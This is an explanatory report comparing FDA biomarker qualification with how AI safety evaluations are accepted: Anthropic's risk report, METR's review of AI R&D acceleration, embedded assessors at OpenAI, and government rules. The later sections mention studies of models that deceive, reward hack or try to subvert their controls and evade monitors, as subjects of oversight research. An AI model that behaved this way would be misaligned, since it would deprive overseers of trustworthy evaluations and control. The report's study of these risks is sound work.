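Product-specific acceptance is even narrower, however, since it covers one drug. The requestor also chooses which use to propose, and the FDA comments on it at each stage, so a bad fit shouldn't come as a complete surprise. This reason is most convincing for a company with a single drug, because a company with several drugs for the same disease has more chances to use whatever the FDA qualifies.

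### The results could count against the drug

Someone has to measure a biomarker in trials to find out whether it works. Montalto said that the teams running drug trials are often reluctant to include a new biomarker, even as a secondary endpoint, because the data "could be used against them." If patients improve but the biomarker doesn't change, reviewers may ask whether the drug really works. The biomarker could be at fault, but the company would have to explain this during its own application.

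A failed trial can also lead researchers to abandon a useful biomarker. According to the working group, people sometimes blame the biomarker when the real cause was the trial's design, the choice of patients or a poor test. At the meeting on early biomarker work, Estelle Marrer-Berger of the drug company Roche pointed out that companies rarely publish such failures. Others may therefore repeat them.

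This risk exists whether or not anyone seeks qualification. It helps explain why there is so little evidence on new biomarkers, but it doesn't by itself give companies a reason to prefer product-specific acceptance.

However, drug companies have more control within their own drug development programs. Wagner explained that in early trials, a sponsor can largely decide for itself how to use a biomarker and can quietly drop one that disappoints. In the qualification program, refusals and withdrawals are public, and a company that contributes data from its old trials to a joint project lets other people reanalyze them.

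### What companies reported in 2014

In 2014, the FDA's drug center and the National Institutes of Health encouraged companies to gather information on what they needed from biomarkers. In response, PhRMA and BIO, the two main US trade associations for drug and biotechnology companies, commissioned a survey. *Industry perspectives on biomarker qualification* (Lavezzari and Womack, 2015) reports the results.

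Twenty-four member companies replied that April, 18 of them publicly traded, including nine of the largest, and six private. The survey had about 300 items. Respondents rated how much a qualified biomarker would improve drug development in each area, and the scientific, technological and regulatory difficulty of qualifying one. They also chose the most useful context of use and the evidence that should be enough to support it, and could explain their answers in their own words.

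Most types of biomarker scored high on both usefulness and difficulty, and none scored high on usefulness but low on difficulty. Respondents saw little need for new biomarkers of damage to blood cells, because they thought good ones already existed. They considered biomarkers of damage to the pancreas hard to qualify and not very useful, because such damage is rare.

For several types of biomarkers, companies rated the regulatory process as a bigger obstacle than the science or the technology. These included biomarkers of sudden liver and kidney damage in patients, which companies also thought would be very useful. They wanted to detect damage while it was still reversible and to tell harmful changes from harmless ones. The FDA has since qualified biomarkers for both organs.

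The survey shows that large companies wanted qualified biomarkers and found the process difficult, but it is less informative about why. It measured complexity, and a company that calls the regulatory process complex might mean that it is slow, that the standards are vague, or that the FDA asks for more than the company wants to provide. The published results don't cover whether companies feared helping rivals or disclosing their data. The numbers for individual diseases were also very small, and the trade associations that designed and paid for the survey were lobbying for changes to the program at the time.

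### What the working group concluded in 2026

Friends of Cancer Research's working group had more experience with qualification. Besides the ten people from drug companies, it included people from PathAI, the Critical Path Institute, the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health and BIO. Many members would benefit from a faster program. The paper doesn't report how many members held each view.

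The group traced the program's troubles to two main causes. The three-stage process requires a complete package of evidence, but in practice evidence on a biomarker builds up gradually over several drug programs. Companies also don't know how much weight a division will give a qualification when it reviews their drug.

Neither cause is free riding, which the group mentions in a table of challenges but doesn't treat as central. Free riding may matter less than the invented example suggests, or the group may have focused on problems that the FDA and Congress can fix. Either way, people who have been through the process complain more about an uncertain return than about sharing that return with competitors.

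### Hard science and too few staff

One simpler explanation for the shortage of qualified tools is that good biomarkers are hard to find. Woodcock told a House hearing in April 2015 that progress was slow because of gaps in the science, according to Inside Health Policy.

Companies may also avoid qualification because it is harder to show that a biomarker works for many drugs than for one. In the invented example, if each company still had to spend its $8 million after a failed attempt, the five companies would gain from trying only if the chance of success were above 75 percent. It would be optimistic to expect that for a new surrogate endpoint.

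But Woodcock also told the hearing that the FDA had let a number of manufacturers use biomarkers confidentially, so some biomarkers were good enough for at least one drug but had no public qualification. Scientific difficulty also can't explain why drug companies submit so few of the projects that do enter the program.

The other explanation is that the FDA has too few people to do the work. Its representatives said at the December 2025 meeting that reviews stall when staff shortages make experts from other parts of the agency unavailable. User fees don't fund qualification, and the working group suspects that fee-funded work takes priority over it. The decision on bone density came almost a year later than expected. Montalto blamed the lack of dedicated staff for long gaps between the stages of AIM-NASH's review and for PathAI's difficulty learning what validation the agency would accept.

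The situation may not improve soon. Woodcock said that after the agency's recent staff losses, patient groups, professional bodies and industry would have to lead biomarker development for the next few years.

Understaffing and weak incentives reinforce each other, because slow reviews make applying more expensive. More FDA funding for the program could show which matters more. Companies and the agency have discussed an increase in their latest fee negotiations, and it should speed up reviews. If drug companies then began to apply on their own, staffing would have been the main obstacle. If only consortia and toolmakers applied more often, that would suggest free riding was the bigger problem.

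### Why consortia and toolmakers apply

The exceptions mostly fit the incentive argument. PathAI still controls the AIM-NASH algorithm after qualification, so a company that uses the tool is PathAI's customer, not a free rider. A toolmaker whose method others could easily copy would have less reason to seek qualification.

Consortia spread the cost, and public or nonprofit money can pay part of it, so companies are less tempted to stay out. Patrick Archdeacon of the FDA said at the meeting on early biomarker work that a neutral organizer also helps competitors pool their trial data, which they need as much as the money. Even then, negotiations can stall over legal and privacy issues, and the companies may have collected different data because none of them designed its trial with the others in mind.

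The type of tool also affects whether companies seek public qualification. Safety biomarkers make up a large share of the projects in the US program. Many companies need to detect liver damage, whatever disease they are working on, and a better way of detecting it gives none of them much advantage over the others. A surrogate endpoint for one disease has fewer users, and the first company to get it accepted may reach the market years before its rivals.

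Bristol-Myers Squibb's three European opinions are harder to explain, since any rival could use them. Perhaps the company valued the EMA's agreement enough not to mind sharing the benefit. Companies do sometimes apply alone, and the many that belong to consortia clearly don't object to qualification itself.

Nobody should expect companies to seek qualification for a tool that few of them need. In the invented example, qualification saves money only if at least four companies need the tool. A rare disease may have only one or two companies working on it, as Hunter syndrome has had recently, and they may do better to prove the biomarker in their own drug applications. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy has concentrated on such cases, looking for ways to reuse the evidence from one drug's review in the next without a qualification decision.

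## What is gained and lost when tools are accepted case by case

Product-specific acceptance usually suits the company that asks for it, but it can waste other companies' money and delay drugs for patients. The case against it is strongest for surrogate endpoints that several companies need, because one company rarely has enough data to validate them. For many other tools, deciding case by case is reasonable. Much of the harm comes from secrecy, and regulators and companies could be more open without qualifying every tool.

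### Repeated work and lost evidence

Tala Fakhouri, who saw many submissions at the FDA's drug center, said in February 2026 that different sponsors kept making the same errors. Pink Sheet reported that she thought a strong qualification program could solve this. Companies can't learn from mistakes in a rival's confidential file, so reviewers may have to explain the same problem to each company.

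In the invented example of five companies that need the same tool, proving it separately cost $10 million more than qualifying it once. Some of that extra money is useful, because five studies in different patients would test the tool more severely than one would, but only if someone can compare the results.

Companies rarely publish what they learned about a biomarker from a failed drug. According to Friends of Cancer Research, nobody systematically captures this evidence, even when it shows how well a test performed. The same is true of evidence from projects that requestors withdraw from the qualification program.

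These losses can also make a surrogate endpoint look more reliable than it is. If a drug improves a biomarker but doesn't help patients, that is strong evidence against the surrogate. But such a drug is likely to fail, so its results are among those most likely to stay in a company's files. Researchers who see only the trials of successful drugs may overestimate how well the biomarker predicts a benefit to patients.

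The published reviews of approved drugs give some of the FDA's reasons for trusting a tool, but other companies can't check those reasons against the patient data.

### What separate decisions do well

A review division knows how large a drug's effect is, how ill the patients are, and what other treatments they have. It can accept an uncertain biomarker for a promising drug in a fatal disease and ask for more evidence when patients already have good options. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy recommends this kind of flexibility, with the amount of evidence depending on how much uncertainty the proposed use creates, not just on the type of biomarker.

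When the FDA qualifies a tool, it makes one decision that has to hold for drugs it hasn't yet seen. It can demand enough evidence to cover the riskiest of those drugs, or it can define the context of use narrowly. Either choice makes qualification less attractive to companies.

Deciding case by case also makes it easier for the FDA to change its mind. A division that begins to doubt a biomarker can ask the next company for more evidence, whereas rescinding a qualification is public and can disrupt trials already under way.

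At a December 2025 meeting, FDA representatives said they had not yet needed to rescind a biomarker's qualification, according to the minutes (FDA, 2025). This is weak evidence that qualification is safe, because the FDA has qualified few biomarkers. Some participants wanted the agency to keep checking that qualified biomarkers predict what happens to patients.

When the FDA changes its mind, the consequences can be small for the agency but very expensive for a company. Regenxbio ran its trial after the FDA had agreed in principle to the protocol, but the agency then rejected the surrogate endpoint.

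The other advantage is that a mistake may affect only one drug. Suppose five companies want to use a biomarker that is in fact misleading. A thorough qualification review has an 80 percent chance of catching the flaw, and each ordinary drug review, with less evidence, has a 60 percent chance.

| | One qualification decision | Five independent drug reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of drugs relying on the bad biomarker | 1 | 2 |
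| Chance that at least one drug relies on it | 20% | 92% |
| Chance that all five rely on it | 20% | 1% |

With these invented numbers, separate reviews lead to more mistakes on average, but they almost never accept the bad biomarker for all five drugs. That could matter a great deal if patients have no other treatments.

In practice the reviews would not be independent. Once one division has accepted the biomarker, other companies will cite its decision, and later reviewers may be less skeptical. The error can then spread by precedent without anyone having done a thorough review. Separate decisions limit the spread of errors only if reviewers keep checking whether the earlier evidence applies to the new case.

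### Whether different decisions are inconsistent

Companies often see inconsistency when the FDA accepts a biomarker for one drug and refuses it for another. Regulators told the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy that the decisions may differ because the circumstances differ. The case of the two Hunter syndrome drugs partly supports this explanation, since Denali had better evidence than Regenxbio.

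To show real inconsistency, someone would have to find two applications with similar diseases, drugs, evidence and risks but opposite outcomes. Outsiders can rarely make that comparison because much of the evidence is confidential, so companies mostly have to trust the regulators, who may well be right.

If the regulators are right, less of the repeated work is wasted. A second company whose patients and drug differ from the first company's would need new evidence anyway, and a broad qualification might hide the differences. But that is no reason to repeat work that carries over, such as showing that a laboratory test gives the same result when repeated.

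The Duke-Margolis Institute accepts that context matters but recommends closer coordination between the FDA's divisions and centers. Regulators pointed out that the institute's first list of recommendations could read as a long set of tasks for the FDA. Companies, academics and patient groups control much of the data, so the agency can't fix the problem alone.

### Bone density and the need to pool trials

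Bone density is the best example of what separate drug applications cannot achieve. A company that tests an osteoporosis drug against a placebo learns how much the drug raised bone density and how much it reduced fractures. But one trial can't show whether drugs that raise density more also prevent more fractures. To find out, researchers need results from many trials, including trials of drugs that worked poorly.

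The academics on the bone density project pooled 50 trials, while a single company usually has trials of only its own few drugs. Even with that data, they took about twelve years to get the first surrogate endpoint through the qualification program.

Pooling data matters even when the results for individual patients look convincing. Friends of Cancer Research's ctMoniTR project, which studies circulating tumor DNA (fragments of a cancer's DNA in the blood), combined data from more than 20 trials, according to the organization's *Meeting Recap*. Patients whose tumor DNA levels fell generally had survival results two to three times better than those of other patients. But at first, a treatment's effect on tumor DNA was only weakly related to its effect on overall survival.

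The organizers said this was largely because patients in the comparison groups often switched to the experimental drug when their cancer got worse. Switching narrows the survival difference between the groups, so a useful drug can look less effective than it is.

The researchers found a stronger relationship between effects on clearance of tumor DNA and effects on progression-free survival. Differences in one effect accounted for about 77 percent of the variation in the other (an R² of about 0.77). Névine Zariffa, who presented the work, said researchers generally look for an R² near 0.7, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 0.5. Paz Vellanki of the FDA said tumor DNA was still not a validated endpoint that could support drug approval on its own, but she encouraged companies to make it a planned secondary endpoint in new trials.

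Pooled data can support a tool's acceptance without formal qualification. Researchers pooled trials of minimal residual disease in myeloma, and the measure then gained acceptance through an advisory vote and draft guidance. The bone density project is therefore better evidence for sharing data than for any particular regulatory procedure. But a formal decision gives the people who assemble the data a clear goal and gives every developer the right to use the result.

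The project also depended on the older, slower approach, because researchers could link bone density to fractures only by using earlier trials that had counted fractures for each drug. If companies stop counting fractures, researchers will have less evidence on whether the surrogate works for drugs that affect bone in new ways. At the December 2025 meeting, some participants asked the FDA to require confirmatory trials for drugs approved on the basis of qualified biomarkers. Such a trial would be a sensible safeguard for a new type of bone drug, although it would reduce the savings.

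### Qualification in tiers

Because evidence on a biomarker builds up gradually, Friends of Cancer Research and its working group want the FDA to recognize biomarkers in four tiers:

| Tier | What the evidence supports | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool validation | The test measures the biomarker reliably | Collecting data in trials |
| 2. Exploratory recognition | The biomarker makes biological sense, with some early clinical support | Exploratory analysis |
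| 3. Development qualification | The biomarker is associated with the outcome of interest | Lower-risk uses in many drug programs; surrogate endpoints only in specific programs |
| 4. Full qualification | The biomarker performs well enough for broad use | Any program within the context of use, including as a surrogate endpoint |

A requestor could enter at whichever tier its evidence supports. If the FDA had already relied on a biomarker in one drug program, that experience should support recognition at tier 3. A company's work on its own drug would then also move the biomarker toward public qualification.

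Tiers could also help organizations share the cost. Rasika Kalamegham of Genentech said in Pink Sheet's *Tiered, Risk-Based Approach Could Increase US FDA Biomarker Qualification Utility* that one organization rarely does all the work on a tool. A toolmaker could show that its test is accurate and leave clinical researchers to find out what the results mean for patients.

However, the lower tiers might not be worth much to drug companies. The FDA has already qualified questionnaires for exploratory use, and companies have not used them as primary endpoints. For surrogate endpoints, tier 3 would mostly record that the FDA accepts the biomarker within particular programs, and companies can already get that acceptance without qualification. The proposal would help most with biomarkers for lower-risk uses, such as choosing patients. It would also give an understaffed agency more decisions to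 make.

Congress would have to amend section 507 to create formal tiers. The working group also wants changes that the FDA could make under existing law, including an easier way to widen a biomarker's context of use. A requestor could describe the likely extensions in advance and agree with the agency on the evidence each would need, as the FDA already lets medical device makers do for some product changes. Easier extensions would address companies' worry that the qualified use won't fit their trial.

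### Qualifying the measurement once

Fakhouri proposed separating the measurement from its clinical meaning. The FDA would qualify a measurement method once for all sponsors. Each company would then have to show only that the measurement is useful in the disease it is studying. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy also asks the FDA to clarify how it can evaluate the two separately.

This proposal addresses the repeated errors Fakhouri described, at least those that concern measurement. It would also suit toolmakers, who know how their tests work but may lack the patients or money for large clinical studies. AIM-NASH already comes close to this model, because PathAI had to validate only the grading of biopsies, not what the grades mean for patients.

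Fakhouri expected the remaining clinical work to be "a much smaller step" than starting from scratch. This is plausible for a tool that selects patients, but not for a new surrogate endpoint. Doctors could measure bone density long before researchers had pooled enough trials to show that it could replace fractures as a trial endpoint.

A measurement may not transfer easily between diseases either. Lauren Brady of the drug company Genmab asked whether an AI model that reads lung cancer scans accurately would do as well with pancreatic cancer. Other panelists at the February meeting suggested public reference datasets on which developers could compare their tools. Such datasets would make it easier to see where a tool stops working, and companies could use them whether or not the FDA qualifies any of the tools.

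### Publishing examples and reusing data

The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy concentrates on improving product-specific acceptance. Its July 2026 roadmap is a preliminary list of 42 recommendations. One is that the FDA publish more examples of how it judged biomarker evidence in individual applications, including accelerated approvals that later trials confirmed and some that they did not.

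Published examples would reveal the reasoning that is now hidden. A company could see which weaknesses reviewers tolerated and why, and others could judge whether two decisions really conflict. The FDA could start publishing them without a new law or qualification procedure, although someone would have to write the examples and remove confidential details.

The examples would need to include failures. If they all came from approved drugs, companies would still not know which approaches had gone wrong elsewhere. The institute also recommends that the FDA report the problems that most often limit the use of biomarkers. A summary of many applications could warn companies about common mistakes without identifying who made them.

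Published examples can't replace patient data, which holds much of the value of failed trials. The roadmap therefore recommends that sponsors write consent forms and data agreements that let researchers reuse samples and results after a trial ends. The institute also wants public-private partnerships to find ways to reduce the cost to the first company that develops a biomarker. Reducing that cost would address free riding more directly than published examples do.

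Friends of Cancer Research suggests making more use of rights of reference, under which one company lets the FDA rely on its data to support someone else's submission. The data can stay private, which might persuade some companies to help with qualification, but they would still need a reason to help their competitors.

### PDUFA VIII and money for qualification

None of these changes will speed up qualification much if the FDA lacks people to review submissions. Reformers therefore hoped for money from PDUFA VIII, the next agreement under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. The agreement will set out what the FDA promises in return for industry fees from October 2027 to September 2032.

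FDA minutes show that industry negotiators presented draft language on drug development tools, including biomarker qualification, on January 6, 2026 (FDA, 2026), and that the agency accepted it two days later (FDA, 2026). The negotiators included Rob Berlin of Vertex and Steve Berman of BIO, who also belonged to the Friends of Cancer Research working group. In its report on the tiered proposal, Pink Sheet still expected the agreement to help the program.

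The proposed agreement, which the FDA released on August 13 (Eglovitch, 2026, *PDUFA VIII*), seems to offer much less than the reformers wanted. The agency would bring lessons from its earlier work on biomarker qualification into routine review, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Neither that summary nor Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) mentions dedicated money for qualification or deadlines for reviewing submissions.

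The agreement could still help qualification indirectly by reserving money to restore drug review staffing to its 2025 level, which could ease the shortage of experts that delays it. But those experts could spend the extra time on drug applications, which have deadlines. At an April meeting, the FDA (2026) listed staffing priorities that included rare diseases and manufacturing facilities, but biomarker qualification is not among those recorded in the published minutes. The proposal would also reduce the program's base revenue by about $48 million.

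The agreement's commitments on product-specific acceptance are firmer. It would continue the Rare Disease Endpoint Advancement pilot through fiscal year 2029 and then move the pilot's support for sponsors into the FDA's regular Type C meetings. Industry had wanted to end the pilot and let any sponsor request such a meeting. The FDA replied that the most novel endpoints need specialists whom ordinary meetings might not provide. It also said that most approved drugs for rare diseases had used established endpoints and would not have needed the pilot.

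Some of the commitments would make the FDA's decisions easier to follow. The agency could publish new rare disease endpoints as case studies, and would hold a public meeting by the end of fiscal year 2028 on how to communicate the use of tools like these. This is a step toward the examples the Duke-Margolis Institute wants, but the agency would not have to explain its decisions on biomarkers in general.

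The agreement is not yet law. Public comments closed on October 16, 2026, and the FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027. Congress then has until September 30, 2027, when the current program expires, to pass a new one. John Stone, the former House staffer, said at the February meeting that Congress often attaches more ambitious reforms to these bills. It could use this one to create the qualification tiers or give the program its own funding.

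## How AI evaluations are accepted today

AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether an evaluation is good enough. A developer tests its own model, argues from the results that the risk is acceptable, and sometimes lets outsiders check the argument. This resembles product-specific acceptance, because the argument concerns one company's models. The main difference is that the tests don't need a regulator's acceptance, whereas a biomarker needs acceptance from an FDA review division.

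### How a test result becomes evidence

The developer starts with a claim about risk. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its *Risk Report*, a 186-page assessment of the dangers its models pose. Part of the report covers misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic claims that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice.

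Anthropic gives four reasons. It considers such misalignment unlikely given its experience with earlier models, and somewhat unlikely given its experience with training processes that researchers deliberately made adversarial. It also thinks the training methods behind the current models were somewhat unlikely to produce it. The fourth reason is its alignment assessment of the current models. Only this reason depends directly on evaluations of those models, so a flaw in the evaluations would weaken the claim without refuting it.

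The developer also needs a threshold, meaning a result that would change its conclusions or plans. Regenxbio had to defend its cutoff for heparan sulfate to the FDA, but an AI developer usually sets its own threshold and can revise it. Anthropic had changed two of its thresholds since its previous risk report, one for automated AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons.

Outside review comes last, if it happens at all. The best example is METR's unusually detailed review of the part of Anthropic's report on automated research and development (R&D). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most advanced AI models.

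### Anthropic's first case on automated R&D

If AI models take over much of the work of building better models, progress could become too fast for safety work and outside oversight to keep up. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to METR's Ajeya Cotra, the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and when AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to something like more computing power (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

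In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself.

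METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on newer evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. With only Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. So METR accepted the company's claim while rejecting the company's evidence for it, much as the FDA can approve a drug without relying on the biomarker its sponsor proposed.

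### The August report and the factor of two

In August 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk low, but with less confidence, because its best tests built from research tasks had become saturated (ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)). That is, models scored so high that the tests could no longer show what the models could not do. Myeloma researchers had a similar problem with response rates.

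METR has had trouble with its own tests too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The August report therefore considered a different kind of evidence, estimates of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the effect was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which the company was less sure. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two (Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative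 than "less than two".

The public wording was defensible but misleading, because readers would have taken "not yet" to mean the company was safely below its threshold. A factor of 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below 2, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely.

In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

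The review appeared almost four months after July 15. An FDA division makes its decision before a company can sell a drug, but Anthropic's staff were using its newest models while METR was still studying the evidence.

### How METR estimated the acceleration

METR collected its evidence between August 12 and October 29. According to Brinsa, Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers, and could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it assessed the company's records rather than running a new test.

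METR's main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, including unreleased models had raised the estimate from about 1.7 (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders who saw only public releases would have missed part of the acceleration.

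The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks was distributed. Other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9. The index alone therefore can't show whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of two.

The result also depends on the choice of baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest rate it had sustained earlier. Suppose the index had risen by 10 points a year during METR's baseline period and by 12 points a year during an earlier one. A new rate of 20 points a year would be twice the first rate but only about 1.7 times the second. METR acknowledged that a fairly slow stretch before late 2025 might make the later increase look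 larger than it was.

METR also used evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase.

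Some of the evidence was much weaker. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was right to give this little weight, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run, and the experiment may lead nowhere.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks. Writers made a similar mistake when they called minimal residual disease a validated surrogate.

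Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thought it showed that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The company had just told investors that it might do so imminently. In an amended securities filing on November 10, it declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic made this decision itself, though METR may have influenced it.

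### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered to its findings. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

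According to Mowshowitz, the redacted parts included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. This is a serious gap, because the danger depends heavily on whether progress will keep speeding up. METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who had the full evidence were very uncertain how to interpret it.

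Redactions also hid part of the dispute over RGX-121, but AI secrecy has a safety justification that drug secrecy usually lacks. If the redacted details would help every developer build powerful models faster, publishing them could increase the risk that METR was trying to assess. The same details would also help Anthropic's competitors, so outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions were for safety.

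Anthropic voluntarily disclosed a good deal in its August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz welcomed the report for this reason, although he found some of the new information alarming.

Another developer could reuse several parts of this case:

- the definition of the threshold, which is public
- METR's method of comparing progress before and after a given date, and of checking the result under other assumptions
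- METR's advice on staff surveys, which is to use larger samples, better framing and more detailed answer options

Another developer could not reuse the internal data or check how much the redacted evidence contributed, and METR's verdict would not apply to that developer's models. A drug company is in much the same position when it reads Huber and colleagues' anonymized review of European advice.

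In drug regulation terms, this is product-specific acceptance, except that the reviewer lacks important powers. METR can criticize Anthropic's evidence, but it can't refuse the model or order the company to produce better evidence.

### The terms of outside review

Anthropic has set different terms for reviews of different sections of the same report. For the section on misalignment, METR worked only from the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. The review of automated R&D used far more internal data, but more of its evidence was redacted.

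In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and share reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, though Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, an AI company discussing a similar role with Anthropic, said evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

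OpenAI introduced safety cases in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, it said it now also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. These stages look a little like the phases of drug development, except that OpenAI set the requirements itself.

The same month, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to act as embedded assessors, meaning outside organizations whose staff work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on the scope of their work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

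Transluce's project is the most relevant to whether anyone can vouch for a test, because it will examine OpenAI's evaluations as well as its models. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks investigating how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded), according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Investigating how well the evaluations capture these behaviors is close to the clinical validation of a biomarker.

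Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will look at whether training encourages this, whether evaluations can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). This matters because readers otherwise can't tell whether an assessor found no problem or was not allowed to look.

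| Review | What the outsiders examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic | The internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
| METR on automated R&D at Anthropic | The private report, internal data and interviews | Anthropic could redact anything not already public |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks, within an agreed scope |
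| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Subversion during training, testing and internal use | Four months, with access limited by agreed rules |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but many AI safety researchers told NPR that the company's new safety program falls far short of this (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that OpenAI had not kept the promise, but thought its partners were credible and the projects worthwhile. Both points are fair, because an assessor with a narrow scope can do excellent work on its assigned question and still miss a danger elsewhere in the company.

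### What governments require

The European Union comes closest to having an official judge of AI evaluations. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The European Commission has been able to enforce this with fines since August 2026, and it can also evaluate models itself.

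The law doesn't list the protocols, but developers can show that they comply by following the accompanying code of practice, which is more detailed. Signatories agree to evaluate their models rigorously, bring in independent evaluators in most cases, and send the Commission a report on each model. The code mentions kinds of evaluation, such as question sets, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It does not approve a particular test or set a score that counts as safe.

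If the Commission accepted a developer's report, the acceptance would be product-specific, because other developers would gain no right to rely on the same tests. The Act also provides for harmonized standards, which are official European technical standards. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. A standard that named a specific evaluation and its proper use would therefore work much like qualification.

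A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, Lawfare reported in October. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. If officials have decided which evaluations they trust, they have not published a decision that other developers could cite. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge does not specify which tests they should use.

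Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, have run their own tests of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic values their knowledge of national security, including cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. But the UK institute is not a regulator, and it has said its evaluations are not comprehensive and do not designate any system as safe.

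The UK institute also publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Any developer can use it to run the same test in the same way, which helps with something like analytical validation, but it can't establish how a score relates to the risk of a real attack.

None of these governments has publicly told developers that they can rely on a particular evaluation for a stated decision about risk. In that sense, no AI evaluation has yet been through anything like qualification.

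### Tests that several developers share

Developers do use some of the same tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all reported results on SecureBio's questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Anthropic and OpenAI have also used LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions that the nonprofit FutureHouse released in 2024.

This is the beginning of acceptance by precedent. A company that uses a familiar test doesn't have to explain it from scratch, and readers can compare its results with earlier ones. But while a precedent in drug regulation usually starts when a regulator relies on a tool, in AI it often starts when one developer chooses a test and others copy it. A test can then become popular without anyone independent deciding that it is good enough.

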